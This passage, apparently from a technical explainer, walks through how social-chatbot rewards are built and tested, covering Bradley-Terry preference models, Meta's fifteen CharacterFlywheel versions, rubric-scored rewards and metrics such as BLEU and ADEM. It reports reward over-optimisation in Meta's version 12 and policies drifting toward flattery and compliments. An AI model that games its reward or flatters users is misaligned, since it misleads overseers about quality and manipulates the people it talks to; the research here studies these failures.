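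$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

A reply of strength 3 therefore beats one of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. A network can more easily produce a score *r* that may be negative, so we write the strength as *p* = *e*ʳ. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the first reply's strength gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

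The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for the scores that make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add up. Maximising that sum is the same as minimising the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

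Here *x* is the conversation so far, *y*_c is the reply the judge chose, *y*_r is the one the judge rejected, and θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the reward model.

Suppose a user says, "I had an awful weekend", and a judge prefers "What went wrong?" to "Do you own a bicycle?" The untrained model scores the first reply 0.5 and the second 1.0, so it gives the judge's choice a probability of σ(−0.5), or 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is 1 − 0.38, or 0.62, in size, so one step of size 1 raises the chosen reply's score to 1.12 and lowers the other's to 0.38. The estimated probability of the judge's choice rises to 0.68, and the loss falls to 0.39. If the chosen reply had already led by two points, the same step would have moved each score by only 0.12, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly produce larger changes. A real step adjusts the network's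 weights rather than the scores directly, which also changes its scores for similar replies.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough comparisons the learned scores approach the true ones, except for an unknown constant. If judges only compare replies to the same message, that constant can differ for every conversation, so a score of 2 in one conversation and 1 in another doesn't show which reply was better.

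*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists several of the model's assumptions about people that often fail in practice, including that a single number determines preferences and that it doesn't matter who is judging. Suppose 60% of people would like a joke after an awful weekend and 40% would prefer sympathy. The loss is lowest when the joke scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the sympathetic reply. If the chatbot then sends whichever reply scores higher, everyone gets the joke, including the 40% who would prefer sympathy.

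Differences in users' preferences matter more for companionship than for factual questions. *Echo-N1* (2025), a report on training an AI companion, points out that one user may find a reply empathetic and another may find it intrusive. It concludes that an average preference cannot guide the training well.

Reward models trained on comparisons don't always outperform those trained on ratings. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), the best model trained on comparisons scored 92.7 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better answer, and the best model trained on ratings scored 93.0. A model trained first on ratings and then on comparisons scored 93.7, probably because the two kinds of data contain different information. RewardBench mostly covers assistant tasks, so these small differences may not hold for casual conversation.

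### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually detailed account of how Meta used comparisons to train a social chatbot. It describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed them between January 2024 and April 2025, starting from Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it.

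Meta wanted people to use the chatbot more. A company can measure use but can't calculate how a small change to the policy would affect it, so the team trained preference models to stand in for it. Each version went through roughly the same cycle:

1. The team sampled recent conversations, limiting any one character to 3% of them.
2. Trained annotators read the character's description and the conversation, then chose the more engaging of two replies. Some judged past conversations, and others chatted with the character and judged each reply as it came. They also flagged needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies.
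3. The team trained preference models on these choices, using the Bradley–Terry loss.
4. Various models wrote candidate replies to users' messages. The policy learned to imitate the candidate with the highest score, provided that the score was high enough.
5. Reinforcement learning raised the policy's score further, with a KL penalty. It optimised one reply at a time, given a fixed conversation.
6. A seven-day A/B test compared the new version with the one in use.

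The pointwise preference model, which supplied the reward, scores one reply at a time, as in the worked example. The pairwise model takes two replies together and estimates which is better. The team used both to compare versions, hoping that a policy that had learned to exploit flaws in one model would not also get inflated scores from the other.

The team trained the same model once on messages sent to the latest version and once on messages sent to older versions. In an A/B test, users who chatted with the model trained on the fresher messages were 10.6% more engaged, by Meta's measure of depth.

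The missing constant in the Bradley–Terry model also made it harder to choose difficult conversations for training. Nie and colleagues first looked for conversations where replies had low average scores. But the preference model gave lower scores to long conversations in general, so this method picked four times too many role-playing and romantic chats. They switched to conversations where the scores of different replies varied most, because adding a constant to every score in a conversation changes the average but not the variance.

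### What the live tests measured

Meta reported the breadth and depth of engagement for each version. Breadth is the average share of the test period in which a user engaged with the chatbot at all. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. The table shows how each changed from the previous version. It also shows how often the pointwise preference model scored the new version's reply above the previous version's, on conversations with users and on internal conversations with annotators and staff.

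| Version | Win rate, user conversations | Win rate, internal conversations | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

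Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions raised engagement. This is true of each measure separately, but only six versions raised both, and only four (10, 11, 13 and 14) raised both by more than the margin of error. That is still a strong record for live tests, and much more convincing than MILABOT's single win.

The preference models don't account for all of the improvement, because the product was also changing. Version 9 could draw pictures on request, and in a test this feature raised breadth by 1.7%, as much as the whole version did. Version 10 began to send pictures without being asked. The team estimates that this and other improvements raised breadth by a further 2.1%.

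Depth is also harder to interpret than it looks, because it leaves out people who never engage. Suppose 100 people send 50 messages each, and a new version attracts 20 more who send five each. Average depth falls from 50 messages to 42.5, although nobody chats less. Depth can likewise rise because casual users leave. The versions that raised both measures are therefore the safest evidence of improvement.

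Before the launch, the team also asked people to compare successive versions side by side. People preferred the new version 50.2 to 52.5% of the time, while the preference model's estimates ranged from 53.6 to 57.6%. The model's estimate was higher than the human figure for all six versions tested, by between 2 and 7 percentage points. The two tests used different conversations, so the gap is approximate. But a policy trained to raise a score will probably do better on that score than in people's judgments.

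Training for engagement also weakened the model in other areas. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of competition mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it came from. The drop may matter little to someone chatting with a fictional character, and later versions partly reversed it.

### When annotators disagree

Instructions make judgements more consistent, but people still disagree about what is engaging. To find out how much this disagreement matters, the team had three annotators judge each pair in a sample of user conversations. It then trained preference models on three sets of labels: those for pairs on which all three annotators agreed, all labels including conflicting ones, and one randomly chosen label per pair.

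| Training data for the pointwise model | Accuracy on one random label per pair | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No training on these labels | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All labels, including conflicts | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Measured against single labels, training seems to have achieved almost nothing. Measured against unanimous pairs, it raised accuracy by about four points.

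An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose 95% of people would choose the same reply in half of the pairs, and opinion is evenly split in the other half. A model that identifies the popular reply in 70% of the clear pairs will match a single random label 59.0% of the time. Improving to 80% raises its accuracy on single labels by 4.5 points, to 63.5%. Opinion is evenly split in a smaller share of the pairs with unanimous labels, so accuracy on those rises by 7.7 points, from 65.5% to 73.2%. No model could exceed 72.5% on the single labels, because a random person's choice is unpredictable when opinion is evenly split.

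The pairwise model's results fit this explanation better. Training improved its accuracy by 1.5 to 2.4 points on single labels and by 5.0 to 5.8 points on unanimous pairs. So disagreement seems to hide much of an improvement when researchers test on single labels.

For training, one label per pair worked as well as three, so a company with a fixed budget can label more pairs once each and save repeated judgements for the test set. Nie and colleagues caution that this may not hold for tasks that need factual precision. The unanimous test is also limited because it leaves out pairs on which tastes differ. Even on pairs where all three people agreed, the trained pointwise model picked the wrong reply 29% of the time.

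Preferences were also hard to predict from one month to the next. A preference model trained on data up to September 2024 was 72.5% accurate on that month's judgements of past conversations, but only 56–58% accurate on the next three batches. On judgements made during live chats, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.0–51.3%, about the same as guessing. The team attributes this to the changing nature of interactive conversations. Adding each new batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch to 63–67%, without much loss on older ones.

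This is a serious problem for a reward because reinforcement learning changes the policy, and the preference model then has to score replies unlike those the annotators judged. Meta kept collecting judgements, using nearly the same instructions each time so that old and new labels would remain compatible. The results support that approach, but they also mean that a company can't buy one set of human judgements and keep training on it.

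### Why user signals only ranked candidates

Meta also had millions of real users, and the team trained smaller models to predict what they would do. One estimated the probability that a user would continue within ten minutes, and others predicted a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a heart or a written comment. In a small study, the predictions of continuing and of thumbs-up largely agreed with the preference model about which versions were better. Even so, Nie and colleagues decided not to use them as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

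- **Delayed feedback.** When the chatbot asked a clarifying question and then answered, users tended to give the thumbs-up to the answer. The model learned to favour long answers over useful questions.
- **Goodbyes.** Users often pressed thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night. The model therefore gave high scores to flattery.
- **Topic.** The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed greatly between, for example, romantic role-play and requests for pictures. The model could predict a reaction from the topic without assessing the reply.
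- **Earlier mood.** The model relied too much on whether the user had seemed happy before the reply.

Comparisons are less vulnerable to the last two problems because the Bradley–Terry loss uses the difference between the two replies' scores. Both replies follow the same conversation, so anything that the topic or the user's earlier mood adds to both scores cancels out. These effects don't cancel in a model that predicts a thumbs-up for a single reply, so a policy trained to raise that model's score could learn to steer conversations towards topics where users give a thumbs-up more often.

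The team did use two of the predictors to help rank candidate replies when choosing examples for the policy to imitate. This is safer because the candidates come from models that haven't been trained to raise the predictors' scores. At worst, the policy imitates a mediocre candidate. Chai had also used its reward models only to choose among candidate replies.

### The failure of version 12

Version 12 had the highest win rate of any version on user conversations, at 70.7%, but the worst result with users. Depth fell by 2.9%, slightly more than the margin of error, and breadth hardly changed. On internal conversations, version 12's win rate was only 43.7%, so the preference model scored its replies below those of version 11 more often than not.

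Nie and colleagues conclude that training pushed the policy towards replies that the preference model couldn't score reliably. This is over-optimisation, in which quality falls while the reward rises. They also think the policy adapted too closely to the kind of user conversations the preference model was trained on, which would explain why it did badly on the internal conversations.

The team then decided that a new version's win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally be about 60%. They would treat a larger gain with suspicion. This rule is unusual for a reward, since it requires engineers to stop while the score is still rising.

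The team's results don't support a limit of exactly 65%. Version 11 had a win rate of 66.5% on user conversations and raised depth by 18.2%. After the team had adopted the limit, version 14 reached 68.1% and produced the largest increase in breadth of any version. Only the pairwise model put version 14 below 65%, at 64.0%.

The gap between the two sets of conversations is a better warning sign. The win rates differed by 27 points for version 12 and by less than 11 for every other version. The pairwise model was less helpful, although the team had hoped that a second model would expose reward hacking. It gave version 12 a win rate of 66.8%, about four points below the pointwise model's figure, and the difference was about the same for the successful version 14. Both models had learned from the same kind of data, so they probably shared many errors. Any rule based on these figures is tentative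 because there was only one clear failure.

### Faults that still needed rules

Annotators' choices can teach a reward model to favour superficial features that often accompany good replies. If the more engaging reply usually has more emojis, the model may reward emojis. The team removed comparisons in which the two replies differed too much in length or number of emojis. It also kept checking whether particular phrases and formats were more common in chosen replies than in rejected ones.

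The team then tested whether the reward caused the spread of emojis. They removed every emoji from the text before the preference model scored it, so emojis could no longer raise the score directly. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48.

Nie and colleagues attribute the spread of emojis to the conversation history. Language models imitate the style of earlier turns, so a chatbot whose previous messages contain emojis will tend to use more. The experiment shows that removing a feature from the reward model's input isn't enough to stop it spreading, but it doesn't prove that the history was the cause. Replies with emojis may also use more excited wording, and the preference model could have rewarded that wording. Training on conversations with the emojis removed would help separate the two explanations.

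The team returned to hand-written rules to fix other faults. The chatbot sometimes repeated itself until it reached the maximum length. The team changed the reward to penalize long replies and stopped some of its training methods from adjusting the marker that ends a reply. It also used a length check to find the messages that caused the problem. Together, these measures reduced such loops by 57.8%.

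The chatbot also overused a few expressions. "OMG" appeared in 4.14% of replies, "LOL" in 3.3% and "mind blown" in 3.2%. An annotator comparing two replies has little reason to object to a single "OMG", because it becomes irritating only when it appears repeatedly across conversations. The team wrote a filter that removed or reduced stock phrases in the training examples and in the conversation histories used for reinforcement learning. Repetitive phrases became 60% less common in conversations with users.

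The preference model tended to favour English replies even when users wrote in Hindi. The team collected more comparisons to correct this and added examples of the failures to the policy's training data, rather than writing a rule. On a set of difficult cases, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

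## Written criteria scored by a language model

Meta's preference model scored replies without giving reasons, so the team had to run experiments to find out why emojis kept spreading. A rubric makes the standard explicit. People write the criteria, as they wrote the 2016 formula, but a language model judges whether each reply meets them. Because a current model can read for meaning, it can usually check a criterion such as "asks about something the user mentioned", which is hard to express as a formula.

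Shan and Shao's *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists interpretability and control among the main advantages of written criteria. A designer can see which criterion a reply failed and can edit a sentence to change what is rewarded in training. Meta, by contrast, had to collect new comparisons to correct its model's preference for English. Judging can also be cheap. In *Autorubric* (2026), the judge cost about $12 for a 50-step training run on a small model, with an average of 7.4 criteria per prompt.

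### From a checklist to a score

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the general method. Each prompt has its own list of criteria. For criterion *j*, the judge gives a verdict *c*ⱼ of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, and the reward is the weighted share of passes:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The team gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Warnings about common mistakes, such as "avoids misinformation", had a weight of 0.9. A reply that passes one essential criterion and one warning but fails one important criterion therefore scores 1.9/2.6, or 0.73. In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This version gave the best results overall but makes it harder to tell why a reply received its rating.

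Gunjal and colleagues tested the method on questions in medicine and science. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, usually from a reference answer. In one experiment, the team trained a model on medical conversations and tested it on 1,000 others, using criteria written by physicians.

| What the judge worked from during training | Test score |
|---|---|
| The question and the reply only | 23.9% |
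| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria generated without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria generated with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Criteria written by people | 34.8% |

The test is also scored with rubrics, which may favour models trained on rubrics, although rubric training also helped on multiple-choice science questions. In the main experiments, a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise, worked less well than criteria written for each question. A message like "I had an awful weekend" has no reference answer, so the 32.0% result is the most relevant one for small talk.

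### Scoring each turn of a conversation

*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied rubrics to conversations of about 10 to 20 turns. The chatbot plays a character with a private goal, such as getting a friend to play a board game faster without offending him. The researchers chose six dimensions of a good turn, and the judge, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, writes two to four yes-or-no criteria for each one. The score for a dimension is the share of its criteria that the reply passes.

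The judge also decides whether the conversation is in its early, middle or late stage and sets the weights accordingly. Early turns emphasise rapport and coherence, middle turns emphasise the goal, and late turns balance the two. The turn score is

$$R_{\text{process}} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

where *r*ᵢ is the score for dimension *i* and the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1.

Suppose the chatbot's goal is to get its friend Sam to go for a walk, and Sam says, "I had an awful weekend." The criteria and verdicts below are invented, but the weights come from a fixed schedule that the team tested for comparison.

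| Dimension | Criteria | "What went wrong?" | "Want to come for a walk tomorrow?" | Early weight | Late weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal advancement | Suggests a walk; names a time | 0/2 | 2/2 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Strategic positioning | Finds out what Sam needs; makes a concrete offer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Relational attunement | Responds to the bad weekend; shows interest in Sam's feelings; applies no pressure | 3/3 | 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
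| Persona consistency | Suits a close friend; keeps the character's style | 2/2 | 2/2 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Contextual coherence | Follows from Sam's message; contradicts nothing said earlier | 2/2 | 1/2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Turn quality | Is brief; keeps the conversation open | 2/2 | 2/2 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The question scores higher than the invitation with the early weights (0.85 to 0.65) but lower with the late weights (0.58 to 0.76), because the designer wants sympathy first and progress later. The invitation also loses marks on two dimensions for ignoring the weekend. Overlapping criteria can therefore give a fault more weight than the designer intended.

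The example applies the same criteria to both replies, but *SocialRL* doesn't guarantee this. Its judge writes the criteria after seeing the reply, so a weak reply may be scored on easier ones. Gunjal and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the rubric before the chatbot answers.

### Combining turn scores with the outcome

To reward success without losing track of which replies helped, Wang and colleagues combine turn scores with a score for the outcome. Every turn earns 0.3 times its turn score, and the last turn also earns the outcome score:

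$$R_t = 0.3\,R_{\text{process},t} \quad (t<T), \qquad R_T = 0.3\,R_{\text{process},T} + R_{\text{outcome}}$$

where *T* is the last turn.

Another network estimates the reward still to come from each point in the conversation, and training uses this estimate as the baseline. If Sam has already refused twice, the estimate is low, so a reply that leads to more reward than estimated gets credit. When the team instead used an average over several simulated conversations as the baseline, the chatbot's success rate was 53.4%, compared with 63.3% using the network's estimate.

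A possible weakness of the formula is that longer conversations can earn more, because turn scores are never negative. Suppose every turn scores 0.8, success counts as 1 and failure as 0. A conversation that ends in success on the fifth turn earns 2.2, while one that fails after ten turns earns 2.4. The team discounts later rewards by 5% per turn, but the failed conversation still earns slightly more, 1.93 compared with 1.90. Success rates rose in training, so the chatbot evidently didn't learn to stall instead of succeeding. A designer could remove the incentive with a penalty for each turn, as in the restaurant system.

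### Removing one part at a time

The team then retrained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with parts of the reward removed or changed. The chatbot talked to GPT-5.5, and a judge model scored whether the chatbot achieved its goal and how GPT-5.5's attitude towards it changed, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Reward used in training | Goal achieved | Change in relationship |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 52.5% | 0.458 |
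| Outcome score only | 53.2% | 0.460 |
| Full reward | 63.3% | 0.516 |
| Without goal advancement | 55.3% | 0.486 |
| Without strategic positioning | 56.1% | 0.479 |
| Without relational attunement | 61.8% | 0.401 |
| Without persona consistency | 62.0% | 0.456 |
| Without contextual coherence | 62.6% | 0.472 |
| Without turn quality | 63.1% | 0.481 |
| Equal weights throughout | 58.7% | 0.472 |
| Best constant weights | 60.9% | 0.468 |
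| Fixed weights for each stage | 60.4% | 0.487 |

Training on the outcome score alone achieved almost nothing, so the turn scores account for most of the improvement. Removing the relational attunement criterion barely reduced success but left relationships worse than before training. This is good evidence that separate criteria can steer separate aspects of behaviour, which a single preference score can't do as directly.

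The smaller differences are less certain. The team repeated each test five times, but that doesn't measure how much the results would vary between training runs. The 2.4-point lead of flexible weights over the best constant ones could therefore be partly luck.

### When the goal reward was removed

*Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* describes another system for conversations with private goals. The chatbot writes a short strategy before each reply. A judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rates progress towards the goal from 0 to 10 before and after the reply, and the reward depends on how much of the remaining distance the reply covered. No progress earns 0.5. Moving from 4 to 7 or from 8 to 9 covers half the remaining distance and earns 0.75.

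Removing this goal reward lowered the chatbot's goal score from 7.63 to 7.21 out of 10 but barely changed its relationship score, which went from 3.40 to 3.39 on a scale from −5 to 5. The researchers also published two conversations between Finnegan, a painter, and Isabella, who treats injured animals. With the goal reward, Finnegan asked about her cases and learned how she had saved a sea turtle. Without it, the researchers say, the two drifted into mutual compliments. Finnegan told Isabella that her commitment was "like a steady lantern in uncertain weather."

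The transcripts differ less than that description suggests. Isabella praises Finnegan's paintings at length in both, and even without the goal reward he asks her twice about new treatments. A single pair of conversations also can't show how often the drift occurs. But the relationship score barely changed, which suggests that a judge scoring small talk for warmth may not penalize an endless exchange of compliments. A rubric without a goal would need another criterion to keep the conversation moving, such as whether each turn adds something new.

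Both systems train goal-directed social dialogue, so their results may not carry over to conversation without a task. Before training, the chatbot in the board-game example failed because its friend was the first to propose a time limit. After training, it suggested a timer and succeeded. The judge gave both conversations the same relationship score, +0.6, and someone who only wanted company might have enjoyed them equally.

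A third system, *UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to role-play. It trains simulated customers to stay in character when a business calls them. The rubric covers faithfulness to the character's profile, consistent style and natural spoken language, and a separate rule checks the format. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 95.2 for playing its role, compared with 89.3 for the model it started from. However, the team first trained it to imitate example conversations, so the rubric may not account for all of the improvement. The simulated customers also have goals, and the rubric rewards them for resisting manipulation and taking the initiative, which would be odd things to reward in a companion.

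### Why ranking may work better than scoring

Training needs numbers, so the quality of the reward depends on both the judge and how its judgments are converted into numbers. The judge can write a verdict of pass or fail, or the program can read the probability that the judge gives to the word for "pass". A third option is a probe, a small classifier that reads the judge's internal activations. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared all three on individual criteria, and the probe agreed best with the reference labels. As a reward for science questions, a probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model raised the trained model's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. Written verdicts from an eight-billion-parameter judge raised it to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much judging time.

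Judges' ratings are also noisy. In the goal-reward experiment, researchers made trivial changes to 50 dialogues, such as adding a space, and had the judge rate eight versions of each. The variance of the ratings ranged from 0 to about 0.6. Their system therefore uses the goal reward only when the ratings of candidate replies differ enough, and otherwise rewards the reply for following the chatbot's strategy. A variance threshold of 0.3 worked best, but this is within the range of the noise, so the system still counts some accidental differences as progress.

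Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, argue that judges that write out their reasoning are better at comparing replies than at scoring them. One existing method shows the judge a candidate reply and a reference reply, and takes as the reward the probability of the word that names the candidate. But once the judge has reasoned to a conclusion, that probability is usually close to 0 or 1. It also reflects the judge's confidence, which may have little to do with how much people would prefer the reply.

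Suppose four candidate replies have probabilities of 0.999, 0.998, 0.999 and 0.997 of beating the reference. The group rescaling used in the training on clarifying questions would turn these into 0.90, −0.30, 0.90 and −1.51. The chatbot would then learn to avoid the second and fourth replies because of differences of a thousandth or two, which may be meaningless.

The team's alternative is to compare the candidates with each other and count wins:

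$$r(x,o_i) = \alpha \sum_{j \ne i} \mathbf{1}[o_i \succ o_j]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *o*ᵢ is a candidate, α sets the scale, and the term in the sum is 1 if the judge prefers *o*ᵢ to *o*ⱼ and 0 otherwise. A judge can prefer the first reply to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. The program can therefore run each comparison several times, take the majority verdict and break any remaining cycles by dropping the least supported preferences.

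Another version counts wins against a fixed set of "anchor" replies from an earlier model. The table shows results on three tests of general chat requests. The policy and the reward models each have eight billion parameters.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 |
| Conventional reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 |
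| Judge's word probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 |
| Wins against other candidates | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 |
| Wins against anchors, majority of eight verdicts | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 |

Ranking beat the word probability on all three tests, even without the extra computation for voting. The judges were trained on human comparisons rather than a rubric, and most of the requests were for help with something, so the method still needs testing on small talk.

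The team also claims that win counts reflect how much better one reply is than another. This is doubtful when candidates compete only with each other. If the judge ranks four replies consistently, the replies' scores are always 3, 2, 1 and 0, even if the top two are almost identical and the last is gibberish. Anchors can reduce this problem, because two replies that beat the same anchors receive the same score.

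### Objections to rubric rewards

One objection is that the scores still depend on the judge model's preferences. Whether a reply is tactful is a matter of opinion, even if the judge must answer yes or no. Designers can ask a narrower question, such as whether the reply acknowledges what the user said. Gunjal and colleagues found that judges of every size tested agreed better with human preferences when they had a rubric, and that the smallest improved most.

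Designers can also test the chatbot with a different judge from the one used in training. *Autorubric* did this, and the result pointed in the same direction as the first judge's. But the researchers had also generated new replies, so they couldn't separate the effect of the judge from that of the replies.

Judges may also reward length and polish. Gunjal and colleagues criticise preference models for this and present specific criteria as a remedy. But a checklist can also favour long replies, because they have more chances to mention what the criteria require. *SocialRL* counters this by including brevity under turn quality. Removing turn quality changed the success rate less than removing any other dimension, so brevity may have had little influence on the reward.

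A reply that says very little can also earn undeserved credit. An empty reply passes "avoids misinformation", so under Gunjal and colleagues' formula it scores 0.9/1.9, or 0.47, on a rubric with one essential criterion and one such warning. The formula in *MetaRubric* (2026) shifts the scale so that avoiding a mistake adds nothing and making one subtracts points, which gives the empty reply zero. The shift cancels out if training only compares replies to the same prompt and rescales their rewards. Neither formula helps if the judge passes a criterion when the reply lacks the required evidence, which *MetaRubric* calls vacuous credit.

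The hardest objection to answer is that the criteria may leave out what matters, as Li and colleagues conceded about their formula in 2016. Rubrics are easier to extend than a formula, and a judge can write new criteria for each turn. A designer can even add "the reply is interesting", which Kuaishou's rules couldn't cover, but that criterion doesn't define "interesting", so the judge has to decide what counts.

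Some systems let a model revise the rubric as the chatbot improves. These revisions could add criteria that nobody thought of at the start. Shan and Shao warn that the criteria may then drift, and that the rubric and the chatbot may reinforce each other's errors.

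## Do the rewards agree with people's judgement?

A reward is worth training on only if it ranks replies roughly as people would. Suppose a user writes, "I had an awful weekend." The chatbot could send a dull but safe reply ("Oh, that's too bad."), a relevant question ("What went wrong?") or warm flattery ("You're so strong, and I love talking to you."). The table shows how each kind of reward would probably rank these replies. The rankings are predictions based on how the rewards work, not measurements.

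| Reward | Probable ranking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Formula from 2016 | Question first | It fits the message and is hard to answer with a stock phrase |
| Discriminator | Flattery last | People rarely talk like this, so it suggests a machine |
| Prediction that the user will continue | Question first, dull reply last | A question asks for an answer |
| Prediction of a thumbs-up | Flattery first, dull reply last | Users tend to reward warmth |
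| Ratings of appropriateness | Dull reply about level with the question, flattery last | The dull reply suits almost any bad news, while the flattery ignores the weekend |
| Choices of the more engaging reply | Question or flattery first, dull reply last | Tastes and instructions decide between the other two |
| Rubric | Depends on the criteria | "Asks about something the user mentioned" favours the question, and "is warm" favours the flattery |

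Rewards from the same family can also disagree. Predictions of whether a user will continue the conversation and whether they will give a thumbs-up are both based on user behaviour, but they rank different replies first. People's rankings also depend on what researchers ask them. In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) noted, as MILABOT's designers did, that people often score generic replies highly. They suggested adding a discriminator to lower those replies' scores.

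### Counting shared words

The simplest automatic score counts the words that a chatbot's reply shares with the reply a person gave. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts shared words and short sequences of words. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) tested such scores on casual Twitter conversations and on technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system.

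One study took 20 conversations each from Twitter and Ubuntu and collected five replies to each conversation: a random line, three replies chosen or written by different programs, and one written by a person. Computer science volunteers rated the replies from 1 to 5. The best version of BLEU had a rank correlation with the ratings of 0.36 on Twitter and 0.04 on Ubuntu. Removing punctuation and very common words lowered the Twitter figure to 0.20. Much of the apparent agreement therefore came from punctuation and words that carry little meaning. Comparing average word vectors gave lower correlations, 0.23 on Twitter and −0.14 on Ubuntu.

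Scores based on shared words fail because good replies to the same message can have no words in common. When someone suggests seeing a film, one person might refuse and propose something active. Another might say, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" Both replies make sense, but if one is used as the reference, the other gets a low score.

The word-vector scores clearly separated some of the programs. A researcher who looked only at those differences could have concluded that the scores measured quality.

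### ADEM and its critics

Lowe and colleagues tried to learn the ratings instead. Crowdworkers rated the appropriateness of 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations from 1 to 5, with one rating per reply. The replies came from three programs and from people. The team's network, ADEM, turns the conversation, the original human reply and the reply under test into lists of numbers, *c*, *r* and *r̂*, and combines them:

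$$\text{score} = \frac{c^{T}M\hat r + r^{T}N\hat r - \alpha}{\beta}$$

*M* and *N* are tables of weights fitted to the ratings, and α and β bring the score into the range 1 to 5. A reply scores well if its numbers, after weighting, resemble those of the conversation and the original reply, even if it shares no words with either.

On 616 unseen replies, ADEM's scores had a correlation of 0.44 with people's ratings, compared with 0.12 for BLEU. A version that didn't use the original human reply reached 0.36. That version is more relevant to live chat, where there is no such reply to compare with.

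ADEM did far better at ranking whole systems. Its average scores for the four sources of replies had a correlation of 0.954 with people's average ratings, but with only four sources, chance would produce a correlation that strong about one time in 20. ADEM's scores agreed less with people's ratings when the replies came from a source left out of its training, with an average correlation of only 0.13. Some of that drop is expected, because replies from a single source vary less in quality.

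*Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019) tested ADEM on altered replies. ADEM gave an average score of 2.75 to Twitter replies that people had rated 4 or higher on average, and the average was still 2.75 when the researchers reversed the word order. The reply "fantastic! how are you?" outscored the real reply 87% of the time, whatever the conversation was about.

Sai and colleagues attributed the narrow range of ADEM's scores to its formula. Once the conversation and original reply are fixed, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in *r̂*, which they argue pushes the scores close together. Lowe and colleagues instead attributed the narrow range to training ADEM to minimise squared error, which heavily penalises extreme guesses when they are wrong. The formula and the training objective could both have contributed.

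In a retrospective on the website ML Retrospectives, Lowe conceded that ADEM generalised poorly. A student had tested it on 84 replies sorted by hand, and short irrelevant replies scored 3.5 on average, the same as short relevant ones. Lowe suspected that the crowdworkers who wrote the human replies had kept them as short as possible, and that ADEM had therefore learned to give short replies higher scores. The team had also compared ADEM's scores with the ratings from the 2016 study and found no correlation, but had left this out of the paper.

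ADEM was a small network trained on little data, and a current language model would easily detect reversed words. The weakness in the testing still matters, because these faults went unseen while ADEM's scores correlated respectably with people's judgement on ordinary replies.

### Scoring a chatbot's conversations with itself

Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019) scored whole conversations in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*. People chatted with 12 chatbots and rated them. The researchers then fitted a linear regression to predict the quality ratings from signals such as sentiment, laughter, questions and similarity in meaning.

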